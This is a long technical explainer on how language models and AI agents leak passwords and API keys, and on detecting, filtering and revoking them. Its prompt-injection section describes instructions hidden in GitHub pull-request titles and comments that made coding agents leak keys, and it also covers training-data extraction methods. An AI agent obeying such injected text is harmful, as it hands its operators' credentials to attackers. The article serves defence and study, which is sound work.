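# Credential and secret leakage from language model outputs: detecting it, stopping a response mid-stream, and dealing with what is already exposed

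## What counts as a secret, and how a streamed answer reaches its readers

A language model leaks a credential when the text it generates contains a password, an API key or another value that gives access to an account or a system. Language models write chatbot answers, code in programming assistants and commands for automated agents, so a leaked credential can reach a person, a log file or another program. Engineers try to keep credentials away from the model, use software to scan its answers for them, and disable any that leak anyway.

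A secret, or credential, is a value that grants access to whoever holds it. IDESG, a US digital identity group, defined an authentication secret as any secret value that an attacker could use to impersonate the account holder. It separated short-term secrets, which work for a limited period, from long-term ones, which work until somebody resets them. Long-term secrets cause most of the trouble after a leak, because a copy found in a log months later still opens the account.

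The values below are invented, or are samples from the issuing company's documentation, and none of them works.

| Kind | What it opens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Password | The account of a person or a service | `Tulip-Anchor-47` |
| API key | A service that other programs call, often at the key owner's expense | `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE` with `wJalrXUtnFEMI/K7MDENG/bPxRfiCYEXAMPLEKEY` (Amazon's samples) |
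| Access token | An account, within limits that the issuer sets | `ghp_xK7mP9qL2wR5nT3vJ8fY` (GitHub's style, but too short to be real) |
| Private key | Servers, signatures, encrypted data | A block of text that opens with `-----BEGIN PRIVATE KEY-----` |
| Database connection string | A database, with its location and password on one line | `Server=db1;Database=sales;User=reports;Password=Tulip-Anchor-47` |

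An Amazon access key has two parts, an identifier that begins with AKIA and a 40-character secret that proves possession. A leaked identifier does not grant access by itself, but the secret is often nearby. Private keys differ from other secrets because their owner does not normally send them anywhere. NIST, the US standards institute, describes an authentication key as one that an authenticator uses to generate its output. The owner's software computes a proof from the key and sends the proof instead of the key. Anyone with a copy of the key can compute the same proofs.

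Language models can also leak personal data, such as a home address or a diagnosis, and confidential prose, such as a draft merger announcement. Secrets differ from both because the issuer can revoke them. Revoking a secret makes the leaked copy stop working, but it doesn't undo what a thief has already done with it. Many secrets also have a format that software can recognise, which a merger announcement lacks. *Understanding Secret Leakage Risks in Code LLMs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists several of these formats, including AIza followed by 35 characters for a Google API key and ghp_ followed by 36 for a GitHub personal access token. The owner of a password can change it in a minute, but software may not recognise it because it can look like any other word on the page.

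### How the text comes out

Models read and write text in tokens, which are unrelated to access tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The model's context is all the text it is working from: instructions, conversation, files, retrieved documents and tool results. The model uses this context to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. At the end, a tokenizer, which converts between characters and tokens, turns the output back into readable text. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) describes this conversion in more detail.

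A model therefore outputs a key over many steps. Chen and colleagues show a 21-character secret that one coding model's tokenizer splits into 17 tokens, most of them single characters. Software that checks the output after the eighth token has less than half of the secret to work with, and that fragment does not yet match any pattern.

Most chat products stream the answer, sending it to the client piece by piece while the model is still generating. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes more than ten seconds at the speeds common in 2026, and few people want to watch a blank screen for that long. Connections can also time out during a long wait, and Anthropic's *Streaming messages* notes that the company's software development kits require streaming for requests with a very large output limit. The same kits can collect the pieces and return one complete message, so a program can receive a stream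 and still check the whole answer before using any of it.

Each piece is called a chunk, and chunks can begin and end in the middle of words. One of Anthropic's examples contains the chunk "ello frien". In another, the "NYC" in a search query about the weather is split between two chunks. A key can also be split at any character, so a stream monitor, the software that inspects a response during generation, cannot just examine each chunk by itself.

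A streamed response can include tool calls and reasoning as well as the visible answer, and a monitor that reads only the answer will miss a key in either. The arguments of a tool call also arrive in fragments. Anthropic's current models finish each argument before the server sends any of it, so a password in a tool call already exists in full on the server when its first characters leave. Anthropic also offers a mode that skips this buffering for speed. Models that reason before answering generate text as they do so, and depending on the settings, the client may receive that text, a summary of it, or nothing.

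### The route to the screen

Suppose a company has put the connection string from the table into the instructions of an internal assistant, and the assistant writes the string into an answer. The fragment "Anchor" then makes this journey:

1. The model produces the tokens on the provider's machines. The provider may keep the request and the answer, for debugging or to investigate abuse.
2. The provider's server turns the tokens into text and packs the text into chunks. It may run a filter of its own at this point. Anthropic's classifiers can end a response partway, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes. The text sent before that point remains in the response, and the response still counts as successful at the level of the web protocol, so an operator who watches only error rates will not notice the stop.
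3. The company's own server, or a gateway that relays traffic between its applications and the provider, passes the chunks on. Many companies put their stream monitor here. Gateways also tend to write request logs and performance traces, and the application may save the conversation to a database.
4. The network carries the chunks to the client. Encryption hides them from most onlookers, but a corporate proxy or a delivery network that decrypts traffic can read them and may log them.
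5. The client, which may be a browser, a phone app, a code editor or a script, joins the chunks together and often saves them in a local history. After a dropped connection, Anthropic's advice is to keep the partial response and send it back in a new request so that the model can continue. If "Anchor" was in the part that arrived, it is now in the context of the next request as well.
6. The screen shows the text. The reader can copy it or photograph it, and no later instruction from the server undoes that.

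A monitor protects only the systems that receive the answer after it does. A monitor at the gateway can keep the password off the screen even though the provider's records already contain it. By the time a monitor in the browser sees the password, it has already passed through every server along the way.

Records can also contain less than people saw. In Anthropic's hosted agent sessions, a client may ask for a live preview of each message before the finished version arrives. A request that ends early produces no finished version, so anyone who later reads only the finished messages would conclude that the previewed text never appeared.

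### Where a leaked secret comes from, and who receives it

Some leaked secrets come from the training data. Developers write keys into their source code and publish it on sites such as GitHub. Model developers collect that code for training, and the model may later reproduce a key from it. This ability to reproduce specific strings from the training data is called memorisation. The key's owner may have no connection to the product that leaks it, and the product's operator has no list of such keys to check answers against.

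The other source of leaked secrets is the context. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, list the usual entry points: a user's message, a prompt template, a source file, a notebook, a tool definition or a server's configuration. From there, they argue, the secret spreads into conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. They based the list on how agent systems work, not on a count of real leaks, and their employer makes a product that keeps keys away from the model. But the entry points are easy to confirm in any agent product. These secrets are easier to trace than those from training data, because the operator's own system sent the model the text that contains them. Software can compare the answer with that text, and a long random string that occurs in both almost certainly came from the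 context.

A key in the context is probably in use today, while a key from the training data is at least as old as the data, and its owner may have revoked it since. But it isn't safe to assume the key was revoked, because Kenney and colleagues cite earlier research in which many keys in public repositories still worked long after they were published. Models also produce strings that look like keys but don't give access to anything, so flagging them is a false alarm.

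The harm a leak does depends mostly on who receives it. Suppose a developer pastes her own GitHub access token into a coding assistant and asks why her script fails. The assistant returns a corrected script with the token in it. She already had the token, so the answer gives her no new access. But if she then shares the conversation with a contractor, or the assistant's memory carries the token into a colleague's session, the token reaches someone who could not access her account before. A detector that looks only at the text would raise the same alarm in all these cases.

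Even the seemingly harmless version carries some risk. Pasting the token already put it within reach of people who read logs, including support staff, engineers, and employees of an outside company that hosts the monitoring data. The assistant's answer adds one more copy. Kenney and colleagues treat the pasting itself as the breach, because it is hard to find out afterwards how far the value has spread. That seems right for a long-lived key with broad permissions, but perhaps excessive for one that expires within the hour.

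Someone allowed to use a system may not be allowed to see its secrets. For example, employees may be entitled to use an internal assistant whose instructions include a database connection string, but the password in that string was never meant for them. The recipient may also be another program. An agent can put a key in a command that a computer runs immediately, or in a request to an outside website, and the key has left the company before anyone reads the transcript.

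### Working figures

The timing examples from here on use round numbers and assume that a model generates 80 tokens per second, with each token holding about 4 characters of prose or 2 characters of a random string, such as a key. At that rate, the model produces 320 characters of prose or 160 characters of a key per second.

| Text | Characters | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paragraph of prose | 800 | 200 | 2.5 seconds |
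| The AKIA half of an Amazon key | 20 | 10 | 0.125 seconds |
| A GitHub personal access token | 40 | 20 | 0.25 seconds |
| A 2,048-bit RSA private key | about 1,700 | about 850 | about 11 seconds |

The assumed speed is a little high for the largest models of 2026 and far too low for the fastest services. In *Claude Fable 5.1*, Artificial Analysis measured that model at 62.2 tokens per second, and it put GPT-6 Astra at 54 in its fastest configuration. DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes closest to the assumption, at 78.1 according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. Willison (2026) reported OpenAI's figure of 1,000 tokens per second for a model it introduced in February 2026. At that rate, the GitHub token in the table would be streamed in a fiftieth of a second.

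OpenAI estimates that a token is about 4 characters of English text, and Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives the same figure for Gemini. Roberts and colleagues tested ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text and consider such rules too simple. The tokenizers differed by roughly 20 to 50 percent on most kinds of text and by a factor of two on digits and emojis. The four-character estimate is good enough for estimating times in seconds, but not for setting an exact limit.

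The number of characters per token is harder to pin down for random strings. *Rare Not Random*, a blog post by the maintainer of the secret scanner Betterleaks, runs the made-up GitHub token from the table of examples through one of OpenAI's published tokenizers. Its 24 characters become 22 tokens, or 1.1 characters per token. The ratio is around 1.5 for three other secrets in the post and 1.2 for the 21-character secret of Chen and colleagues. In a large collection of labelled secrets from real code, 98.6 percent fell below 2.5. Passwords made of ordinary words are the exception, with ratios closer to that of prose.

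So 2 characters per token is on the high side for a random key. This makes the timing estimates cautious, because a real 40-character key would take 27 to 36 tokens and between a third and a half of a second, which leaves a monitor more time than the table allows. But it can also make a holdback too short. A holdback is the recent text that a monitor withholds until it knows the text is not part of a secret. An engineer who withholds 20 tokens to cover 40 characters would in practice cover only 22 to 30, and the start of the key would already be on the reader's screen, so it is safer to measure a holdback in characters.

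## Judging what a model can repeat from its training data

If a key appears in an answer but nowhere in the context, the model has either memorised it or made it up. The two cases look the same, and in most experiments so far, invented keys were more common.

### How training stores a random string

During training, the model assigns a probability to each token in existing text, given the tokens before it. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. It does this for a key just as it does for any other string. With ordinary prose, these adjustments mostly build up general patterns such as grammar. A random key has no pattern to learn, so the model can only predict it better by storing the fact that its characters follow the text before it.

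Even a tiny model can memorize a secret from its training data and repeat it. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a network of about 600,000 parameters on 5 megabytes of financial news, with one added sentence containing a Social Security number. When they entered the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model supplied the rest. They had stopped training at the point where the model predicted unseen text best, so training for too long doesn't explain the result. Standard remedies for overtraining also didn't prevent them from recovering planted numbers.

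Repeating text in the training data makes a model more likely to memorise it. A literature summary in *FictionalQA* (2025) calls this the most widely corroborated result in the field and adds that larger models need fewer repeats. *Merlin* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which memorisation grew with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

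The size of the rest of the training data matters too. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted up to 256 copies each of passages and biographies in the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The same number of copies led to weaker memorization in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Carlini and colleagues had earlier found an extreme case in Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on billions of word sequences. A phrase they planted 10,000 times became only about 1,000 times as likely as a random alternative, still far too unlikely for their methods to extract.

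Commercial training sets are even larger. Wei and colleagues put Llama 3's at 15 trillion tokens. A key that appears only once in a corpus of that size is probably at low risk of being repeated, although the larger size of the models raises that risk. The risk is higher for a key that people have copied into thousands of files.

The evidence on timing is mixed. Wei and colleagues found that models can forget text that they see early in training and never again. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) found in *Unmasking the Secret Code* that a few copies near the end of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, could leave a stronger trace than many more copies earlier on. But *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, gives tentative evidence that book passages from the first 9 trillion tokens of training were memorised better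 than those from the following 3 trillion. The date a key leaked therefore gives its owner little evidence about whether a model can repeat it.

Whether a model can repeat a key depends partly on the text around it. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, list provider identifiers, service URLs and variable names as anchors that make a key easier to memorise. If a key always follows the name of one unusual project, that name may be enough for the model to reproduce it. A line of code that appears in a thousand files with a different key in each does little to single out any one key.

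Whether a model can repeat a secret also depends on whether it could copy the secret from earlier in the text during training. Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models to rewrite rough emails that ended in a four-digit code. When the draft showed the code, the model learned to copy it and could not later recall the code from a draft that lacked it, even after many repeats. When the draft hid the code, the model had to predict it from the sender's name and the rest of the email, and could learn to recall it reliably. Ordinary pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, scores the model on the whole text, so the model must always predict a key's first appearance in a file and can copy only later ones.

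### Measuring it with planted secrets

The number in the first experiment was a canary, a made-up secret that a tester plants to see whether it comes back out. Carlini and colleagues wanted a measure that would register partial memorisation as well as complete recovery. They had the model score every value that the canary could have taken, sorted the values from most to least likely, and noted the rank of the one they had planted. They defined its exposure as

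exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value)

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, and log₂ of a billion is 29.9. If the planted number ranks first, log₂ of its rank is 0 and the exposure is 29.9 bits, the maximum. If it ranks 1,000th, log₂ of its rank is about 10 and the exposure is about 20 bits. A typical number that the model had never seen would rank halfway down the list, for an exposure of 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses someone with access to the model would need.

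In one run, the canary 281265017 ranked first. The runner-up, 281265117, differs in one digit, and the model assigned it about a fifteenth of the canary's probability. The rest of the top nine were also slight variants.

A high rank does not mean that the model will output the number when somebody asks. In the same run the most likely first digit was 0, although the canary begins with 2, so a user who simply let the model finish the sentence would have got something else. A user who already knew the first few digits might have got the rest. Carlini and colleagues also wrote a search program that looked for the most likely complete value. It always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. (The estimates can exceed the 29.9-bit maximum because they come from a fitted curve.)

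Real keys have too many possible values to rank them all. A GitHub personal access token has 36 characters after its prefix, of which 30 are random and the last six are a checksum that GitHub computes from the rest. The random characters alone give about 179 bits of possible values, so a tester has to compare the true value with a sample of alternatives and extrapolate its rank.

To check that canaries behave like real secrets that people write down, Carlini and colleagues used emails from the company Enron that a US regulator had made public. For each of several employees, they trained a separate model on that person's messages. They tested ten credit card and Social Security numbers that appeared in the messages and could extract three.

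Schwarzschild and colleagues give a reason for caution when a developer reports that a model did not repeat planted canaries. In one of their experiments, codes that appeared only twice in the training data scored well above the baseline when other codes in the same data appeared up to 64 times, but the same measurement showed nothing when every code appeared twice. They recommend testing with the secret visible, hidden and replaced by another. They also recommend reporting actual recovery alongside exposure, because the model may not write the code that ranks first.

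### Experiments with real keys

In 2021 Carlini and colleagues recovered training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by generating many samples and ranking them by likelihood. Their paper also defined a string as k-eidetically memorised if some prompt makes the model produce it even though it appears in no more than k training examples. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) repeats this definition. The smaller k is, the more worrying the result is for someone whose key leaked only once.

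In *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023), Huang and colleagues removed credentials from public source files and let programming assistants fill the gaps. GitHub Copilot made 8,127 suggestions, of which 2,702 contained a plausible key, and 200 of those keys existed on GitHub. Amazon's CodeWhisperer produced 129 plausible keys in 736 suggestions, and 18 of them also existed. So roughly nine in ten of the plausible keys had no known original. Only two keys worked when the researchers tried them, and both were examples from the documentation of Stripe, a payment company.

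In *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran five open models themselves, so they could see the probability of every token. They found a recognisable pattern in memorised keys. The first few tokens are uncertain, since many keys could follow the same code, but then the model settles on one key. By the tenth token, the probabilities for the 100 real Google keys in their sample were above 0.9, while those for invented keys ranged from 0 to 0.9. The models also tended to generate invented keys one character at a time and sometimes got stuck in loops while doing so.

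Nie and colleagues used these differences to steer the models towards memorised keys. From 1,200 source files they obtained 1,076 real secrets across the five models, compared with 845 from an ordinary search for likely completions and 230 from the approach of Huang and colleagues. They counted a secret as real if it still worked, or if they found it on GitHub and it was not just a usage example. About 40 percent of their plausible candidates were real by this definition, a much higher share than in the Copilot experiment.

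The share of plausible keys that were real depended heavily on the type of key. Nie and colleagues also tested eight other types, with 100 prompts for each. Their method produced 181 plausible Stripe live keys, of which 47 were real, and 101 plausible GitHub personal access tokens, none of which were real. The models had probably memorised few Amazon access key identifiers apart from widely shared samples such as AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE.

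### Extraction from deployed models

Providers of commercial models often do not show token probabilities, so the method of Nie and colleagues does not directly apply to those models. Zhao and colleagues tried to work from the generated text alone. They asked the target model to complete slightly altered versions of ordinary code that calls an online service. They kept the completions in the right format and trained a smaller model on their own machine to imitate them. They then drew many candidates from the smaller model and discarded those that looked degenerate.

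The controlled part of the study fine-tuned three open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on short code snippets planted with 100 keys from each of five providers. The planted keys were private, so a model could only have learned them from this fine-tuning. The table gives the range across the three models. The last column covers the prompts closest to the original code.

| Provider of the key | Keys recovered, out of 100 | Share of plausible candidates that were real |
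|---|---|---|
| Google | 56–65 | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 45–57 | 22–23% |
| OpenRouter | 39–51 | 8% |
| Stripe (test keys) | 5–60 | 5% |
| OpenAI | 6–17 | 2% |

Averaged over the five providers, taking each model's most likely completion recovered 28, 30 and 44 keys out of 100, and the full method recovered 35, 35 and 49. Much of this came from the fine-tuning and little from the sophistication of the attack. Only about 2.4 percent of the plausible OpenAI keys were real, so an attacker who collects them holds about 40 invented keys for each real one and has to find a way to tell them apart.

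Zhao and colleagues then gave a single code prompt to three deployed models. Qwen3-27B returned two DeepSeek keys and a Google key, GPT-Codex 5.3 returned a DeepSeek key, and Claude Haiku 4.5 returned two DeepSeek keys. GitHub searches turned up a public match for every key. The researchers did not test the keys, for ethical reasons.

A model could hardly produce an exact match for a long random string it had never been exposed to, so these results are good evidence that deployed commercial models contain some real key strings and can output them. The results don't show how often this happens, because Zhao and colleagues present the keys as representative examples and do not say how many candidates they sifted through to get them. A public match also means that anyone searching GitHub could already have found the key without a language model, although the model keeps its copy after the owner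 deletes the file. A string that appears in public code may also be a sample that people copy from documentation, as were the two working keys from Copilot.

The figures in the table are not estimates for ordinary models. Each fine-tuning set held only 100 short snippets, so each key accounted for far more of the training than a key among trillions of tokens would. The attack also began from code that resembled the planted snippets. When Zhao and colleagues changed the code more heavily, the real share for Google and DeepSeek keys fell to between 17 and 19 percent. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own repositories is much closer to these conditions than the developer of a general-purpose model, so it should treat the leakage in the table as a risk to its own keys.

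### Live keys in the training data

A model can memorise only the keys that are in its training data, and public data contains many. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection, counted 23.8 million secrets in the public GitHub commits of 2024, up 25 percent in a year. Kenney and colleagues, who cite this count, note that it depends on what GitGuardian's detectors cover and how it treats duplicates, and that it doesn't establish that any of the secrets worked.

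*Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes how Truffle Security, another maker of scanning software, searched 2.67 billion web pages in the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many model developers use. The company counted only secrets it could log in with, and found 11,908 of them, of 219 types. They appeared on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in a thousand.

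The most worrying finding is that 63 percent of the working secrets appeared on more than one page. A single key for the neighbourhood-rating service WalkScore appeared 57,029 times. Many of these keys, including nearly 1,500 for the mailing service Mailchimp, were in the code that websites send to every visitor's browser. Several thousand of the keys later stopped working because Truffle Security contacted the vendors whose customers were most affected.

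The title of Leon's post overstates what the scan found, because the scan covered the public Common Crawl archive and not the data that DeepSeek trained on. Developers filter and deduplicate Common Crawl before they use it, and Leon acknowledges that the company could not examine any proprietary training set.

Secrets can also enter training data through conversations with chatbots. In a public collection of programming chats, *WildCode Revisited* (2025) identified 111 conversations containing real API secrets, and in 84 of them the user had supplied the secret. Those contained 34 distinct keys, because some users had pasted the same key repeatedly. Some of the secrets still worked when the paper came out.

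### Removing copies and removing keys

Repetition drives memorisation, so removing duplicates from the training data reduces it. *Merlin* cites a 2022 study by Lee and colleagues in which deleting exactly repeated passages cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. It also cites later work by Shilov and colleagues, who found that near-duplicates contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact ones. However, removing duplicates can miss repeated keys. The WalkScore key appeared across 1,871 subdomains, presumably on pages that had little else in common. Software that looks for duplicate documents or long repeated passages would keep most of those pages, and so most copies of the key.

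Filtering tries to remove the keys themselves from the training data. *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models for Code* (2024) describes how the developers of SantaCoder ran a standard secret scanner over their data and deleted what it flagged, and how another team trained a detection model, starpii, for the same job. But a filter can only remove what it recognises. Carlini and colleagues consider filtering good practice, though never complete, because nobody can list all the formats and typing errors in advance. They tried to automate filtering by training two models on separate halves of the data and removing sentences on which the two disagreed. This missed some secrets, and it fails if the same secret occurs in both halves.

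Developers can also change how the model is trained. *Apertus* used Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the score that training optimizes, so the model never learns an unbroken sequence. Recall of planted book passages stayed at the baseline no matter how often they appeared in the training data. This result may not hold for keys, which are much shorter than book passages, and an attacker who is missing one character of a key can try every possibility.

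Differential privacy offers the strongest protection in these experiments. The training software limits how much any one example can change the model and adds random noise. In the test by Carlini and colleagues, ordinary training left a canary with an exposure of 31, and they could extract it. With even a very small amount of noise, the exposure dropped to about 3, while the model's error on test data rose from 1.17 to 1.26. Training took 10 to 100 times as long, which would be a serious obstacle for a large model. The guarantee also applies to single examples, so it is weaker for a key that appears in many of them, such as one on 57,029 pages.

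### Deciding whether a key-shaped output is real

An owner has a list of its real keys, which none of these researchers had. Suppose a customer reports that a public chatbot wrote a GitHub-style access token next to a company's name. The company should first compare the string with every access token it has on record, including revoked ones. The random part has more than 10⁵³ possible values, so an exact match can't be a coincidence. It means the chatbot reproduced a real token, and the company should revoke that token if it still works.

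A near match deserves almost as much attention. The runners-up in the ranking by Carlini and colleagues were all slight variants of the true number, so a string that agrees with a real key in all but a few characters probably means the model has stored the key and reproduced it with a mistake. The next attempt may be correct. Companies often compare secrets by their hashes, short fingerprints that change completely when a single character changes. This method misses near matches, so it is worth comparing fragments as well.

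If nothing on the list resembles the string, it may be invented, a documentation sample, or somebody else's. Checking the issuer's documentation takes a minute. An exact search of public code can show that the string exists outside the model, but it also reveals the string to the search engine's operator, so it should come after the check against the company's own records. Finding no match is only weak evidence that the string is invented. Nie and colleagues warn that their count of real secrets is a lower bound, because a key that had expired and disappeared from GitHub would have looked invented to them. Keys from private repositories would look invented too.

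Trying the key is a firmer test of whether it is real, but only its owner or issuer should do so. Logging in with a stranger's credential may be illegal, even to warn them. Someone who finds the key can report it to the issuer, who can look it up without using it. A failed login shows that the key does not work now, but it may have been real in the past.

The remaining clues are weaker:

- **Format and randomness.** These checks find strings that look like keys, and invented keys look like keys. In one of the tests by Zhao and colleagues, extra checks for randomness and repetition raised the real share of the candidates only from 6.2 to 6.9 percent.
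- **Token probabilities.** An operator who runs the model can look for the pattern that Nie and colleagues describe, a hesitant start followed by near-certainty. A memorised documentation sample shows the same pattern. On one model, such a sample was the main reason why fewer than half of the tokens that their scoring program labelled as real belonged to real secrets.
- **Evidence about the training data.** An owner may want to know whether a model trained on the file that contained the key. Wan, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Does Your Neural Code Completion Model Use My Code?*, could tell with 73 to 84 percent accuracy for two older kinds of model, but had difficulty with the larger CodeGen and StarCoder.

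None of these justifies dismissing a string that might belong to the company. If the company's records are incomplete, as they often are for keys that individual developers created, the issuer can usually say whether it issued the key and to which account.

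## Tracing how secrets in the context get out, and keeping them out

A key in the context is easier to deal with than a memorised one, because the operator can usually change the software that put it there, while the owner of a memorised key cannot remove it from a model that somebody else trained. Most problems come from agents, which are language models that software runs in a loop so that they can read files, run commands and call other services. Agents take in much more text than chatbots and write to many more places than the screen.

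### Ways in and ways out

A secret can enter the context by several routes:

| Route | Typical case |
|---|---|
| A user's message | Someone pastes a key, or a whole settings file, along with a request for help |
| The system prompt | A developer writes a connection string into the assistant's standing instructions |
| A configuration file | A tool's settings contain a key, and the agent software loads them with the rest |
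| A file the agent reads | The agent opens a project's `.env` file, where developers often keep keys |
| A tool result | A command or web request returns text that happens to include a key |
| Debug output | A script prints its settings, and the agent software passes the printed text to the model |

Pasting is the easiest of these to count. In *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) scanned 230,935 sessions from an open-source agent for security work. In 1,059 of them (0.46 percent), the user had pasted at least one credential into a prompt, most often in lines copied from an `.env` file. One user's GitHub access token appeared 1,023 times in three sessions. The users worked in security and knew that the software logged their prompts, so the rate may differ elsewhere. The scan looked for known key formats, so it would have missed most ordinary passwords.

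Secrets that arrive by the other routes are easier to overlook. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a key in an agent's session logs that nobody had typed into the conversation. The agent had run a command that lists running programs, and one of them had a key for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service on its command line. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of coding agents, reports another accident. The test software had left API keys from four vendors in every agent's environment variables, the named settings that an operating system passes to each program it starts. In one run, an agent called OpenCode listed these variables and printed all four keys.

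Once a key is in the context, the model can copy it into its reply, a piece of code, the argument of a tool call or a message to another agent. Logs can record the key even if the model never repeats it. Most agent software sends the whole conversation so far with each new request, so if a key enters at step 10 of a 60-step session, the model provider receives it 50 times.

### One key's path through a session

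In this invented session, a developer asks a coding agent why a nightly job that books parcel deliveries keeps failing. The job uses the made-up key `bp_live_T7qWz93mKd5x`, which gives access to the company's courier account.

1. At the start, the key is in the project's `.env` file, and the job loads it from there. The model has not received it.
2. The agent runs the job to see the failure for itself. Somebody once added a line that prints all the settings, and the agent software adds the printed text to the context. The next request carries the key to the model provider, and so does every request after it.
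3. The model wants to test the courier's service directly, so it writes a command with the key in it. Other programs on the computer can see the command while it runs, and the command history may keep it.
4. The model writes an automated test for the job and copies the key in as a sample value. The agent saves the file to the company's code repository.
5. The agent hands the remaining work to a second agent and includes the printed settings as background. The second agent's context and logs now contain the key too.
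6. The agent tells the developer that the time limit was too short and that it has raised it. This reply does not contain the key.

The courier was entitled to receive the key in step 3, and the developer already had access to it. The model provider, the colleagues who can read the repository and the people who can read the second agent's logs did not need it. A stream monitor that scanned only the final reply would have found nothing. If the agent software had scanned the printed text in step 2 before adding it to the context, none of the later copies would exist. The model could still have tested the courier's service by referring to the setting by name.

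### Skills that print their secrets

Accidents like the one in step 2 are common in agent skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that equip an agent for a particular task. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, a random tenth of the 170,226 on the online marketplace SkillsMP. It found 1,708 separate issues in 520 skills that exposed credentials, about 3 percent of the sample.

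The researchers first searched the skills for credential-related keywords and for code that passes credentials to printing, file or network functions. They ran the 3,156 candidates in isolated containers under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with fake keys, each traceable to a single skill. Three reviewers then checked the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously. They cleared 907 because those skills had sent credentials only where their documentation said they would and where the task required it.

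Carelessness explained 437 of the 520 skills and 1,371 of the issues:

| Fault | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Printing credentials in logs or other output | 1,007 | 352 |
| Writing credentials into source code, documentation or settings | 249 | 107 |
| Passing credentials insecurely, for example on a command line | 110 | 77 |
| Leaving credentials in temporary files, caches or command histories | 5 | 5 |

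Printed output therefore caused 73.5 percent of the issues that came from carelessness, or 59 percent of all 1,708. Programmers have always printed values while testing, which does little harm on their own machines. But agent software captures whatever a script prints and adds it to the context so the model can see whether the script worked. One skill for Google's office software printed an access token and the refresh token used to obtain new ones, so anyone who could talk to that agent could ask the model for both.

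The other 83 skills were malicious. One offered weather forecasts, but its script read the user's credential file and sent it to an outside address. The marketplace removed all 83 after the researchers reported them.

Secrets in the source code were harder to remove. Developers on GitHub often copy repositories, and these copies, called forks, do not pick up later deletions from the original. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that developers removed credentials from 107 original repositories, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks. (They also say that developers fixed 91.6 percent of the 107 cases, so the number of cleaned repositories may be closer to 98.) A thief can use a key found in a fork until its owner revokes it.

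The total of 520 is probably too low. The keyword search ruled out 8,343 skills before anyone ran them, and the code analysis lost track of a credential when a script copied it from one variable to another. But the paper seems to overstate how many skills leak in ordinary use. It reports 466, yet 237 of the 520 leaked in at most one of three ordinary test runs. Those 237 were counted because they exposed credentials when the researchers hid instructions in the content the skills processed.

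### Prompt injection

Such hidden instructions are called prompt injection. The model wrongly follows text in a document, web page or tool result as an instruction. It receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as a single sequence of tokens, and it cannot reliably distinguish which parts to obey. Kenney and colleagues cite a benchmark in which none of the ten defences tested against such attacks proved robust.

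To steal a key in this way, an attacker needs an agent that reads text the attacker can write, can access a secret, and can send text somewhere the attacker can see. Agents that work on public software projects often meet all three conditions. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes an attack that security researcher Aonan Guan found with researchers at Johns Hopkins University. It worked against three agents that run on GitHub's automation service: Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. The attacker put instructions in the title of a proposed code change or in a comment, and the agents leaked API keys and access tokens through GitHub itself, so blocking their access to other websites would not have stopped the attack.

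An attacker may also be able to get around protections that run inside the agent. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, lists attacks in which settings files in a repository bypassed the step where the agent asks whether to trust that repository. Protections are safer in a separate program that the agent cannot change.

### Leaks between agents

In the courier example, the second agent received the key even though the reply to the user didn't contain it. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often this happens with private information in general, using 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each task typically came with 29 private fields, and the agents needed about three of them. The study counted a leak whenever one of the other fields appeared in a channel. Five models ran the tasks, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator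 and a worker, which produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

The table shows the seven channels they defined and the results for two agents. The figures for tool arguments and logs come from a smaller test with 100 tasks per model.

| Channel | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final answer to the user | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Arguments sent to tools | 62–86%, depending on the model |
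| System logs | Higher than for tool arguments |
| Results returned by tools | Not measured at scale |
| Files and stored records | Not measured at scale |

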